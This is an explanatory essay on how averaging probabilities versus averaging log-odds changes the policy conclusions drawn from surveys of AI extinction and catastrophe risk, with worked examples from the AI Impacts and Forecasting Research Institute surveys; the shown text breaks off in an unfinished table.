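# How the choice of opinion-pooling method changes the policy implications of AI risk surveys

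## What AI risk surveys ask, and why their answers must be combined

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for the same event into one probability. It is useful when experts disagree about a risk and someone still has to decide what to do. Disagreement about artificial intelligence (AI) is extreme. AI researchers and experienced forecasters give estimates ranging from below 0.1% to 50% or more for the chance that AI will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. Several respectable methods can pool these estimates, and their results can differ enough to reverse a decision.

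Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of some disaster at 1% and another puts it at 50%. These probabilities are degrees of confidence, from 0% (impossible) to 100% (certain), because there have not been enough AI disasters to calculate a frequency. The plain average of the two is 25.5%, but one can also average their log-odds. The odds of an event are p divided by (1 − p), where p is its probability, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

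| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 0.0101 | −4.595 |
| Second forecaster | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the log-odds, converted back | 9.1% | 0.1005 | −2.298 |

Two equally weighted forecasts of 1% and 50% combine to 25.5% if we average the probabilities, which is linear pooling, and to about 9% if we average the log-odds. Averaging the log-odds is called geometric pooling because it is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The results differ because small probabilities that are close together can be far apart in log-odds. The step from 1% to 0.01% is about as large in log-odds as the step from 50% to 1%. If the forecaster at 1% moves to 0.01%, the linear pool falls only to 25.0%, while the geometric pool falls to about 1%.

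If the disaster would cause a loss of $100 billion, its expected cost (probability times loss) is $25.5 billion under linear pooling and $9.1 billion under geometric pooling. A $15 billion safeguard that is certain to prevent the disaster is therefore worth buying under linear pooling but not under geometric pooling. The action threshold is the probability above which a safeguard's expected benefit exceeds its cost. For a safeguard that costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a loss L, the threshold is C/(rL), which here is 15/100, or 15%. If the safeguard only halved the risk, the threshold would be 30%. Both pooled probabilities are below that, so the choice of method wouldn't change the decision.

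The two forecasters are invented, but real groups differ as much. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A legislator can't act on both figures, and in practice tends to act on neither. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger observes that people debating AI policy assume the risk is big enough to matter but rarely state their estimate of it.

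### Three surveys

The figures that people quote come mostly from a handful of surveys. The largest of those used here is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they collected the names of researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, found 18,459 working email addresses, and received responses from 2,778 people. Respondents were offered $50, or a charity donation of the same value, for taking part, regardless of their accuracy.

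The extinction question had three wordings, and respondents saw one at random. The outcome was always "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The basic wording gave the cause as "future AI advances" and set no deadline. The second narrowed the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third used the basic cause with a limit of 100 years. The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively. Nearly every respondent also divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome from machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was also 5%.

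AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of 31 October 2025, the survey's lead, Katja Grace, wrote that the results were coming soon. They still seem to be unpublished as of early December 2026, so the 2023 figures are the latest available.

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, had far fewer participants, 169, and asked much more of them. They were 89 experts on AI and other threats and 80 superforecasters, generalists who had been among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments on short-range questions. Participants forecast on 59 questions, argued in teams, and wrote explanations of their forecasts, competing for prizes for good ones. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or cut the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Another asked about an AI catastrophe,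 meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster for accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and the other superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The hope is that careful people with the same evidence will reach similar answers, so predicting their answers takes much the same thought as working out the truth. There is some evidence that people who do well at this also do well on short-range questions, but none yet for long-range questions.

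Reciprocal scoring rewards knowledge of the other participants. A participant who privately believes the risk is 20% can earn a high score by correctly predicting that the superforecasters will say 0.4%. The superforecasters outscored the experts, but their whole advantage came from predicting fellow superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small circle who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so familiarity alone might explain their advantage. This matters because, within both groups, people with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates.

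FRI's other project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has asked the same people a new set of questions roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts across the first three rounds: 119 in policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can also win prizes for accuracy.

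The prizes are based on proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect the best score when they report what they really believe. For yes-or-no events, LEAP uses the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Someone who believes in a 10% chance and reports 10% expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090. Reporting 1% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.098, and reporting 30% raises it to 0.130. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top few can weaken this incentive by tempting people to report more extreme forecasts than they hold. When no outcome will be known in time, they plan to use the panel's own later estimates or methods such as reciprocal scoring.

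LEAP's ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered the catastrophe question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate medians for different rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. To get a single figure from LEAP, a reader must first decide how likely each scenario is.

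| Survey and group | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Expert Survey, basic wording | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI advances | None | 5% |
| 2023 Expert Survey, narrower cause | The same, from inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| 2023 Expert Survey, with time limit | The same, from AI advances | 100 years | 5% |
| Tournament, AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
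| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | Catastrophe related to AI | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | Catastrophe related to AI | 2100 | 10% |

### The median, and what it leaves out

Every figure in that table is a median, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, or the midpoint of the middle two when there is an even number of answers. Anyone who quotes a median has therefore already pooled the answers, perhaps without realizing it.

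Survey authors have good reasons to report the median. If five forecasters say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, the median is 5%, and it stays at 5% if the last of them switches to 99% or the first to one in a billion. This helps when some answers are careless or confused. In the 2023 Expert Survey, for example, 196 people gave at least one set of answers in which the probability that an AI milestone had been reached fell as the years went by, which is impossible. The median also avoids the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds, because the middle forecaster is the same on either scale. With an even number of forecasters the choice remains, because the middle two answers have to be averaged. If the only forecasts are 1% and 50%, the median is 25.5% using probabilities and about 9% using log-odds. Murphy and colleagues add that, in research on combining forecasts, the simple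 median consistently performs quite well across different settings.

The median depends on which side of the middle each estimate falls, but not on how far away it is. Compare a panel of five who all say 5% with a panel who say 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 60%. Both have a median of 5%, but the second panel's average is 25%. If a safeguard is adopted only when the estimated risk reaches 15%, the second panel's average would justify it and the median would not. Pooling methods differ in how much influence they give the two people at 60%.

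Medians also need not add up to 100%, even when the outcomes cover every possibility. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the medians for the five long-run outcomes are 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which total 75%. Averages of the same answers do total 100%, so Murphy and colleagues report averages instead of medians when they show how experts divide their confidence among scenarios. The spreads and averages of the extinction answers are much more informative than the medians, and they come up again when the pools are recalculated on real data.

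### Wording and time horizon

Pooling takes the answers as given, so if a question pushes everyone's answer in one direction, the pooled estimate moves the same way under any method. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring as persistent weaknesses of expert surveys, and all three occur in the AI surveys.

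Grace and colleagues worded the extinction question in three ways, and the answers to two of them conflict. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, and another asked only about cases caused by losing control of AI. The narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one, yet its median was 10%, against 5% for the broader one. Different people answered each version, but they were assigned at random, and with 661 and 1,321 respondents, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The phrase about control probably brought a vivid route to extinction or disempowerment to mind, which doubled the median even among people who work with numbers for a living.

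Some changes in phrasing have had larger effects. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when this would hold for every *occupation*. The aggregate forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. In a separate study by Karger and others, members of the public gave a median risk of extinction from AI of 5% under one phrasing and about 1 in 15 million under another. The second phrasing asked for an answer in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning.

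It is unclear how far that last result applies to AI researchers. AI Impacts replies that the result has been found only once. It also argues that a researcher whose real estimate was one in a million, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have presumably come across other small risks to compare it with, give similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest. These are reasonable arguments against an error of six orders of magnitude but weaker ones against a smaller error, and Grace and colleagues themselves allow that a similar effect might apply "at some scale" to their respondents.

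Anchoring is a particular concern for pooling because it makes people's answers resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The background material for the tournament's question on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. An expert who then wrote 3% or 5% may have reached that figure independently or may have stayed close to a listed estimate, and counting how many experts gave similar answers can't show which.

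Respondents may sometimes have answered a different question from the one intended. LEAP's first round asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. Murphy and colleagues at first reported the results as probabilities, with a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But the share of panelists who choose a scenario is not the probability that it happens. Someone certain of rapid progress who expects a quarter of the panel to deny it should answer 75% for "rapid". The pseudonymous critic titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents had probably misread the question. The LEAP team changed the wording of its report but held that the main findings stood. The problem makes it harder to combine the two conditional catastrophe medians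 into one overall figure, because the scenario percentages are the obvious weights.

The term "AI risk" also covers very different events. LEAP's median expert gives a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, but only a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity dies by the same year, even assuming rapid progress. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. LEAP's experts give a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, even if progress is rapid. The most likely explanation is that "catastrophic" meant something much milder to the MIT panel, and averaging the two figures would not give the probability of any specific event.

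Differences in time horizon cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. LEAP's median under rapid progress is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so a pooled forecast for a five-year budget and one for the century differ tenfold before anyone chooses a pooling method. The 2023 Expert Survey found a median of 5% both with a 100-year limit and with no limit. The researchers surveyed may think that nearly all the danger falls within the next century or so, or they may not have taken the deadline into account. Survey dates also matter. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, and its participants have not updated their forecasts since.

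### Who answers

Fifteen per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached took part in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues point out that surveys with such long invitation lists typically get response rates of around 10%, so 15% is respectable, but we can learn little about bias from that comparison. When more than half of a population doesn't respond, the responses alone cannot rule out any value for the population's median. How well the survey's median represents the population therefore depends on whether the people who didn't respond resemble those who did.

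There is fairly good indirect evidence that the respondents are representative. The invitation described the topic vaguely and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so few can have quit when they reached the extinction questions. AI Impacts calculates that if those who quit were all among the least worried, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which is still 5%. A similar check tests whether worried people were more likely to respond. Only 10.3% of respondents called the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs. If all of them gave answers above the median, removing them would move the median to 0.5 × 89.7%, or about the 45th percentile of the original answers, so it would hardly change. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%.

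Risk estimates differed between groups of respondents. AI Impacts found that 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field, so the median for this more experienced group was below 5%. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher risk estimates.

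The question matters more for FRI's samples, because their members signed up for months of work. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore reflect who agreed to take part. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues list about 4,000 people in their expert sampling frame, and 280 of them (7%) completed at least one of the first three rounds. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. They correct for this by weighting. Taken alone, that correction counts each respondent with such ties as about half a person (14/28) and everyone else as about 1.2 people (86/72). The aggregate results barely changed. But weighting can only balance recorded traits,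 so it would not correct the results if people who think AI is overblown were less willing to spend 44 minutes a month forecasting it.

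## The case for averaging probabilities

Linear pooling can give some experts more weight than others. If experts 1 to n give the probabilities p₁ to pₙ and have weights w₁ to wₙ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), imagine three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. Averaging their probabilities with equal weights gives 50%. If the third, who doesn't work on polio directly, gets a weight of 1/5 and the others get 2/5 each, the average is 46%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the method to Stone in 1961 or even to Laplace. Most people who average forecasts do it because it is easy, but there are also serious arguments for it.

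### When one expert is right and nobody knows which

Suppose that exactly one expert has the right model of the world, that the other forecasts add nothing to that expert's, and that we can't tell who it is. The law of total probability then fixes the answer:

P(event) = the sum, over all experts, of P(this expert is right) × P(event, if this expert is right)

The second factor is the expert's forecast. The sum is a plain average if the experts are all equally likely to be right, and a weighted average otherwise.

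In a simple example, two urns each hold 100 balls, with 1 black ball in the first and 50 in the second. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a ball from it. In 200 rounds, we would expect 100 draws from each urn and 51 black balls in total (1 + 50). That is 25.5% of draws, which matches the linear pool of 1% and 50%. The geometric pool of about 9% is wrong here, and anyone who accepted bets on black at those odds would lose money on average.

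Alex Mennen relied on this model in a 2021 post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, on the condition that we have no idea which expert is the good one *even after seeing the forecasts*. If an answer of 50% makes us doubt the person who gave it, the weights are no longer equal. The philosopher Toby Ord described a similar default in an online debate about pooling the same year, treating the real probability as equally likely to be any of the estimates unless told otherwise.

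On this view, the weights should also change as evidence comes in. Suppose we trust two experts equally, one gives a development an 80% chance, the other gives it 20%, and it then occurs. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the first expert's weight becomes (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%. Elkin and Pettigrew credit the general result to Raiffa (1968). Critics object that linear pooling with fixed weights lacks external Bayesianity, a form of consistency under new evidence, but if the experts are rival models, the mistake is to keep the weights fixed.

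The argument is a proof, so one can only dispute its assumptions, and it is far from obvious that they hold for AI forecasters. Mennen gives a case where they don't. Two experts start at 50%, and each moves to 25% after finding separate evidence of 3 to 1 against the event. Together they have evidence of 9 to 1 against, so the right answer is 10%, but any average of their forecasts is 25%.

Ord gave a more extreme example. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to players A, B and C, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately report a 50% chance that C will win. Either of them would have reported 0% if they held the king, so C must have it, and the pooled probability should be 100%. Ord concluded that no formula can be right in general if its only input is a list of probabilities, because one also has to know how the experts arrived at them.

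### Averaging the expected costs

If everyone accepts the same loss L, an expert's probability pᵢ implies an expected loss of pᵢL, and the average of these expected losses is L times the average probability. For a $100 billion loss, the forecasters' probabilities of 1% and 50% imply expected losses of $1 billion and $50 billion. Their average is $25.5 billion, the same as the expected loss at the linear pool's probability of 25.5%.

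The same is true of a safeguard's net benefit. The $15 billion safeguard that is certain to work loses $14 billion in expectation if the first forecaster is right and gains $35 billion if the second is. The average is a gain of $10.5 billion, and under linear pooling a safeguard is worth adopting exactly when this average is positive.

Ord's main example in the debate has the same structure. One option is worth 10 for certain. Another is worth either 500 or nothing, and two experts put the probability of 500 at 10% and 0.1%.

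| Second expert's probability | Linear pool | Value of the gamble | Geometric pool | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.05% | 25.25 | 1.04% | 5.2 |
| 0.0000001% | 5.00% | 25.0 | 0.001% | 0.005 |

In both rows, linear pooling favours the gamble and geometric pooling favours the sure 10. In the second row, geometric pooling would still favour the sure 10 if the prize were a thousand times larger. If the second expert gave a probability of exactly zero, it would do so however large the prize. Ord found this crazy, arguing that if the prize is 500,000 and one of two experts gives a 10% probability of winning, one should take the gamble however low the other expert's probability is.

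This argument adds less to the first than it may seem to. Any pooled probability can be multiplied by a loss. Linearity shows that averaging probabilities gives the same result as averaging expected costs, but someone who rejects the first can reject the second too. The argument does clarify the policymaker's choice. Using a geometric pool in a cost-benefit calculation gives the forecaster who puts the risk at 1% more influence on the expected cost than the one who puts it at 50%, even though both nominally have equal weight.

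The case for averaging probabilities also depends on experts agreeing about the size of the loss. Suppose the forecaster at 1% thinks the loss would be $1,000 billion and the forecaster at 50% thinks it would be $100 billion. Their expected costs are $10 billion and $50 billion, an average of $30 billion. Averaging the probabilities and the losses separately gives 25.5% × $550 billion, or about $140 billion, which is more than either forecaster's expected cost. When experts disagree about both, analysts should calculate each expert's expected cost before averaging.

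Finally, averaging probabilities works only if the quantity of interest is proportional to the probability being averaged. Ord considered two experts who put an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%. Their estimates imply expected lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505 years. Averaging the annual probabilities instead gives 5.05%, which implies a lifespan of about 20 years. A version of this problem arises with AI risk. Suppose two experts put the annual chance of catastrophe at 1% and 0.01%, the same every year. Over a century, these become 63.4% and 1.0%, which average 32.2%. Averaging the annual figures first and then compounding gives 39.7%. For a loss over the century, 32.2% is the right figure, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence for the more optimistic expert, and compounding a fixed average ignores that evidence.

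### Pooled probabilities that add up

Questions about AI risk overlap. Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, and a catastrophe by 2050 is also a catastrophe by 2100. Suppose two experts divide 100% among the first three outcomes below, and we pool each row separately.

| Outcome | Expert A | Expert B | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Catastrophe short of extinction | 9% | 30% | 19.5% | 17.1% |
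| No catastrophe | 90% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| Catastrophe of either kind | 10% | 50% | 30% | 25% |

In the linear column, 10.5% and 19.5% add up to 30%, the same as averaging 10% and 50% directly. This property is called marginalization, and it means that merging outcomes and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then merging. Geometric pooling lacks this property. Its two kinds of catastrophe add up to 21.9%, but the direct pool is 25%, and the three exclusive outcomes total only 96.9%. A government using geometric pooling would therefore get a different expected loss if it calculated the two kinds of catastrophe separately rather than together, even if it used the same loss figure for a catastrophe.

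The usual fix is to take the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each of the three outcomes and rescale the results to total 100%. That gives 5.1%, 18.7% and 76.2%. The chance of a catastrophe has fallen from 25% to 23.8% only because the list now splits it into two kinds. Mennen objects that the direction of such shifts is predictable: whatever the experts think, splitting one outcome can only raise the pooled probability of the others. A sound forecast shouldn't move in a direction we can predict.

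Linear pooling avoids this because it has eventwise independence: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Averaging 10% and 50% gives 30%, whatever probabilities the experts assign to other events. Dietrich and List point out that this lets a panel deal with events one at a time and prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing the pooled probability of one event by adding or removing others. The 2023 Expert Survey, for example, divided the long-run future into five kinds of outcome, but it could as easily have used four or eight.

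Rescaled geometric pooling can change a probability that everyone agrees on. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people both put the chance of no rain at 1/2, but one gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, while the other gives heavy rain 1/3 and light rain 1/6. The pooled chance of no rain is about 51.5% rather than 50%.

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that this applies to other methods besides geometric pooling. If there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only methods that have eventwise independence and leave the experts' opinions unchanged when they agree about everything. McConway showed that eventwise independence and marginalization are equivalent.

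The theorem has limited relevance to actual surveys. It doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question, where geometric pooling is consistent. It also assumes that the same people, with the same weights, answer about every event. AI Impacts put its three wordings of the extinction question to different respondents, so even averages of the answers can contradict one another. We also can't give biologists more weight on pandemics and computer scientists more weight on AI without risking pooled probabilities that don't add up, as Dietrich and List explain. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that when respondents contradict themselves, the linear pool is usually contradictory too, whereas the probabilities in the rescaled geometric pool always add up.

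Some theorists reject eventwise independence. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who asks two professors of political science whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. One professor gives no probability to Nixon's being an extraterrestrial, and the other evidently gives it some. This difference is an excellent guide to which professor to trust about the house, but a method that pools each event separately with fixed weights can't use it. The sensible response is to set the weights after reading all the experts' answers, then use those same weights to average the probabilities of every event. This gives up strict eventwise independence, but the pooled probabilities still sum to one.

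A further objection is that pooled probabilities needn't behave like one person's beliefs, since no single person holds them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) attributes this view to the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek, and reports that no formula can have both marginalization and external Bayesianity. The objection seems right for a mere summary of opinion, but it is less convincing for figures that a government will use to budget for several overlapping risks.

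### Doing better than a random expert

In the 2021 debate, the computer scientist Eric Neyman used the Brier score, LEAP's squared-error penalty, to justify linear pooling in another way. Suppose someone has to submit a forecast, knows only that one expert says 10% and another says 50%, and considers copying one of them at random. If the event happens, the expected penalty is (0.9² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.53. If it doesn't, the expected penalty is (0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.13. A fixed forecast between 10% and 50% can have a lower penalty than random copying in both cases.

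| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Smaller of the two improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 25% (geometric pool) | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | −0.0325 |
| 30% (linear pool) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 35% | 0.4225 | 0.1225 | 0.0075 |

For a forecast x, the improvement over the random expert is 0.53 − (1 − x)² if the event happens and 0.13 − x² if it doesn't. Raising x increases the first and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at x = 0.3, the average of the two forecasts. The guaranteed improvement of 0.04 is the variance of the forecasts, the mean squared distance from their average (here 0.2²), so averaging helps most when experts disagree most. The geometric pool of 25% doesn't guarantee an improvement, because it does worse than the random expert if the event happens.

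In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) proved the general result for any number of experts and any weights, and showed that each scoring rule in a broad class has its own best pool. For the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the best pool is the geometric one. So the argument supports linear pooling only for someone who prefers the Brier score. Neyman and Roughgarden regard that preference as a value judgment about small probabilities, since 1% and 0.1% are nearly the same forecast under the Brier score but quite different under the logarithmic score.

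This is the weakest of the arguments for linear pooling. A random expert is a low standard to beat, and if 10% and 50% are both far too high, so is their average, 30%. Ord also warned that a good Brier or logarithmic score may not be the right aim when the probability is used in a cost-benefit calculation. Geometric pooling has also scored better than linear pooling on resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

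### One high answer sets a floor

With n equally weighted experts, the linear pool is always at least the highest answer divided by n. If one person on a panel of ten answers 50%, the pool is at least 5%, whatever the other nine answer. Differences among the low answers, meanwhile, have little effect on the pool. FRI's concerned and sceptical groups, at 20% and 0.12%, average 10.06%. If the sceptics had said 0.0012%, a hundred times less, the average would have been 10.0006%. New evidence that lowered only the sceptics' estimate would therefore barely change the pool.

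A very low probability may reflect evidence that other experts lack, and linear pooling can then fail, as Neyman (2024) shows with an example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and seen nothing, and therefore gives it 0.04% and the other two beds 49.98% each. A second expert has done the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the linear pool gives that bed only 49.98%, while the rescaled geometric pool gives it about 94.6%.

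A very low probability may also come from someone who has no special evidence. Mennen describes two experts who forecast the next 20 tosses of a coin. The first treats every sequence as equally likely, which gives each about one chance in a million. The second gives 10% to one particular sequence. The higher probability is the surprising claim here, because nobody would make it without a reason. Linear pooling gives that sequence about 5%, and geometric pooling gives it about 0.03%.

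Mennen also worries about unreliable respondents. Probabilities are bounded by 0% and 100%, but log-odds are unbounded, so a single careless answer can move a geometric pool by any amount. If ten forecasters all say 5% and one switches to one in a billion, the linear pool falls to 4.5% and the geometric pool to 0.9%. Linear pooling protects less well against carelessly high answers. If that forecaster switches to 99% instead, the linear pool rises to 14.4% and the geometric pool only to 10.1%.

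Averaging probabilities may suit a policymaker who faces a very large loss. Ord imagined two surveyors who inspect a holiday flat and put the chance that it will collapse tonight at 50% and 0.00000000001%. The geometric pool is about 1 in 3 million, which would make the flat seem safe, but nobody should sleep there. The decision depends on the chance that the first surveyor is right, and the extra zeros in the second surveyor's estimate are little evidence about that. Another participant replied that 50% is absurd for almost any building that someone is renting out, so the first surveyor is probably confused or joking. That is a reason to give the first surveyor less weight, but not to average log-odds.

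Under linear pooling, a high estimate can change a decision even when it gets little weight. Suppose a safeguard is worth adopting if the risk is above 1%, and let w be the chance that FRI's concerned group, which puts the risk at 20%, is right rather than the sceptics, who put it at 0.12%. The safeguard is worth adopting if 20w + 0.12(1 − w) is more than 1, which requires w to be above 4.4%. A policymaker who gives the concerned group even a 5% chance of being right should therefore adopt it, since the weighted linear pool is 1.1%. The geometric pool with the same weights is 0.16%, well below the threshold. Lowering the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to zero would raise the required w only to 5%, so the exact size of their estimate hardly matters for this decision. If both groups gave very low estimates, the differences between them would matter again, and the linear pool would reflect them.

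The reply fails when the high answer deserves almost no weight. A commenter on Mennen's post imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers: nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, and anyone who trusted it would waste a lot of money on tickets. A second commenter kept the same ten numbers but asked about the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people reason from the length of the sequence, but the tenth is the one to believe, because they have looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. We can dismiss the outlier in the lottery because we can calculate the odds. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophe, so a policymaker who wants to give the most worried forecasters a weight near zero needs some other reason to think they are wrong.

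## The case for averaging log-odds

When most forecasts are low, geometric pooling gives the least worried forecasters more influence than linear pooling does. Its defenders think they often deserve it. In the same notation as for linear pooling, the geometric pool is the probability p for which

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

Neyman and Roughgarden imagine a meteorologist advising the governor of Florida on whether to evacuate Miami. Three equally trusted weather models give chances of 10%, 25% and 70% that a hurricane will hit the city directly. The odds are 0.111, 0.333 and 2.333, and their logarithms are −2.197, −1.099 and 0.847, which average −0.816. Raising e to that power gives odds of 0.442. This is a probability of 0.442/1.442, or 30.7%, compared with 35% from the linear pool.

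The geometric mean of the probabilities themselves depends on how the question is phrased. The cube root of 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.70 gives a 26.0% chance of a hit. The same calculation on the chances of a miss (90%, 75% and 30%) gives 58.7%, which implies a 41.3% chance of a hit. The two results total only 84.7%. Rescaling them to total 100% removes the inconsistency and produces the geometric pool, in which the chance of a hit is again 30.7% (26.0 ÷ 84.7).

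### Averaging the evidence

The main theoretical reason to average log-odds is that evidence adds up on that scale. Under Bayes' rule, a person updates by adding the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to their old log-odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Neyman therefore describes log-odds as units of evidence strength. If several experts start from the same probability and then learn different things, the geometric pool is the forecast of an imaginary expert who started from that probability and saw evidence of average strength.

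Suppose two experts both start at 10%. One finds evidence favoring a disaster by 9 to 1 and moves to 50%. The other finds separate evidence against it by 11 to 1 and moves to 1%. The two findings nearly cancel out, so someone who knew both would be at 8.3%. The geometric pool of 1% and 50% is close to that, at 9.1%. The linear pool is 25.5%, which is about three times too high here, although it was exactly right when the two numbers described two urns.

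The reason for averaging the evidence instead of adding it is less clear. If two experts both start at 10% and each finds separate evidence of 9 to 1 in favour, both will arrive at 50%. Averaging their probabilities or their log-odds also gives 50%, but the right answer is 90%. Extremizing is an attempt to fix this.

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when geometric pooling of two reports is exactly right. It is right when both experts have the same evidence, though linear pooling is then right too. It is also right when two experts with separate evidence both double their log-odds. If each starts at 50%, has evidence of 4 to 1 and reports odds of 16 to 1, the geometric pool is 16 to 1, which is what the two pieces of evidence justify together. This defence is fragile because the experts have to exaggerate more as the panel grows. With a hundred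 experts, each would have to multiply their log-odds by a hundred.

Suppose two evaluators estimate how often an AI model fails at some kind of task. One sees 12 failures in 20 attempts and the other sees 18 in 20. Each forms a probability distribution over the failure rate, and the geometric pool of the two distributions is what someone would believe after seeing 15 failures in 20. Adding the evidence together would give 30 failures in 40, which is correct only if the evaluators used different tasks. Averaging is a cautious choice when nobody knows how much the evidence overlaps. AI forecasters read many of the same papers and arguments, so some caution seems reasonable.

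### Pooling before or after new evidence

A pooling formula is externally Bayesian if a group gets the same answer whether it pools its forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Linear pooling with fixed weights lacks this property. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain regularity conditions, geometric pooling with weights that sum to 1 is the only formula that has it.

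Suppose two experts put the chance of a disaster at 10% and 50%. A warning incident then occurs, and both agree that such an incident is nine times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. Each expert's odds of disaster rise by a factor of nine.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Geometric pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
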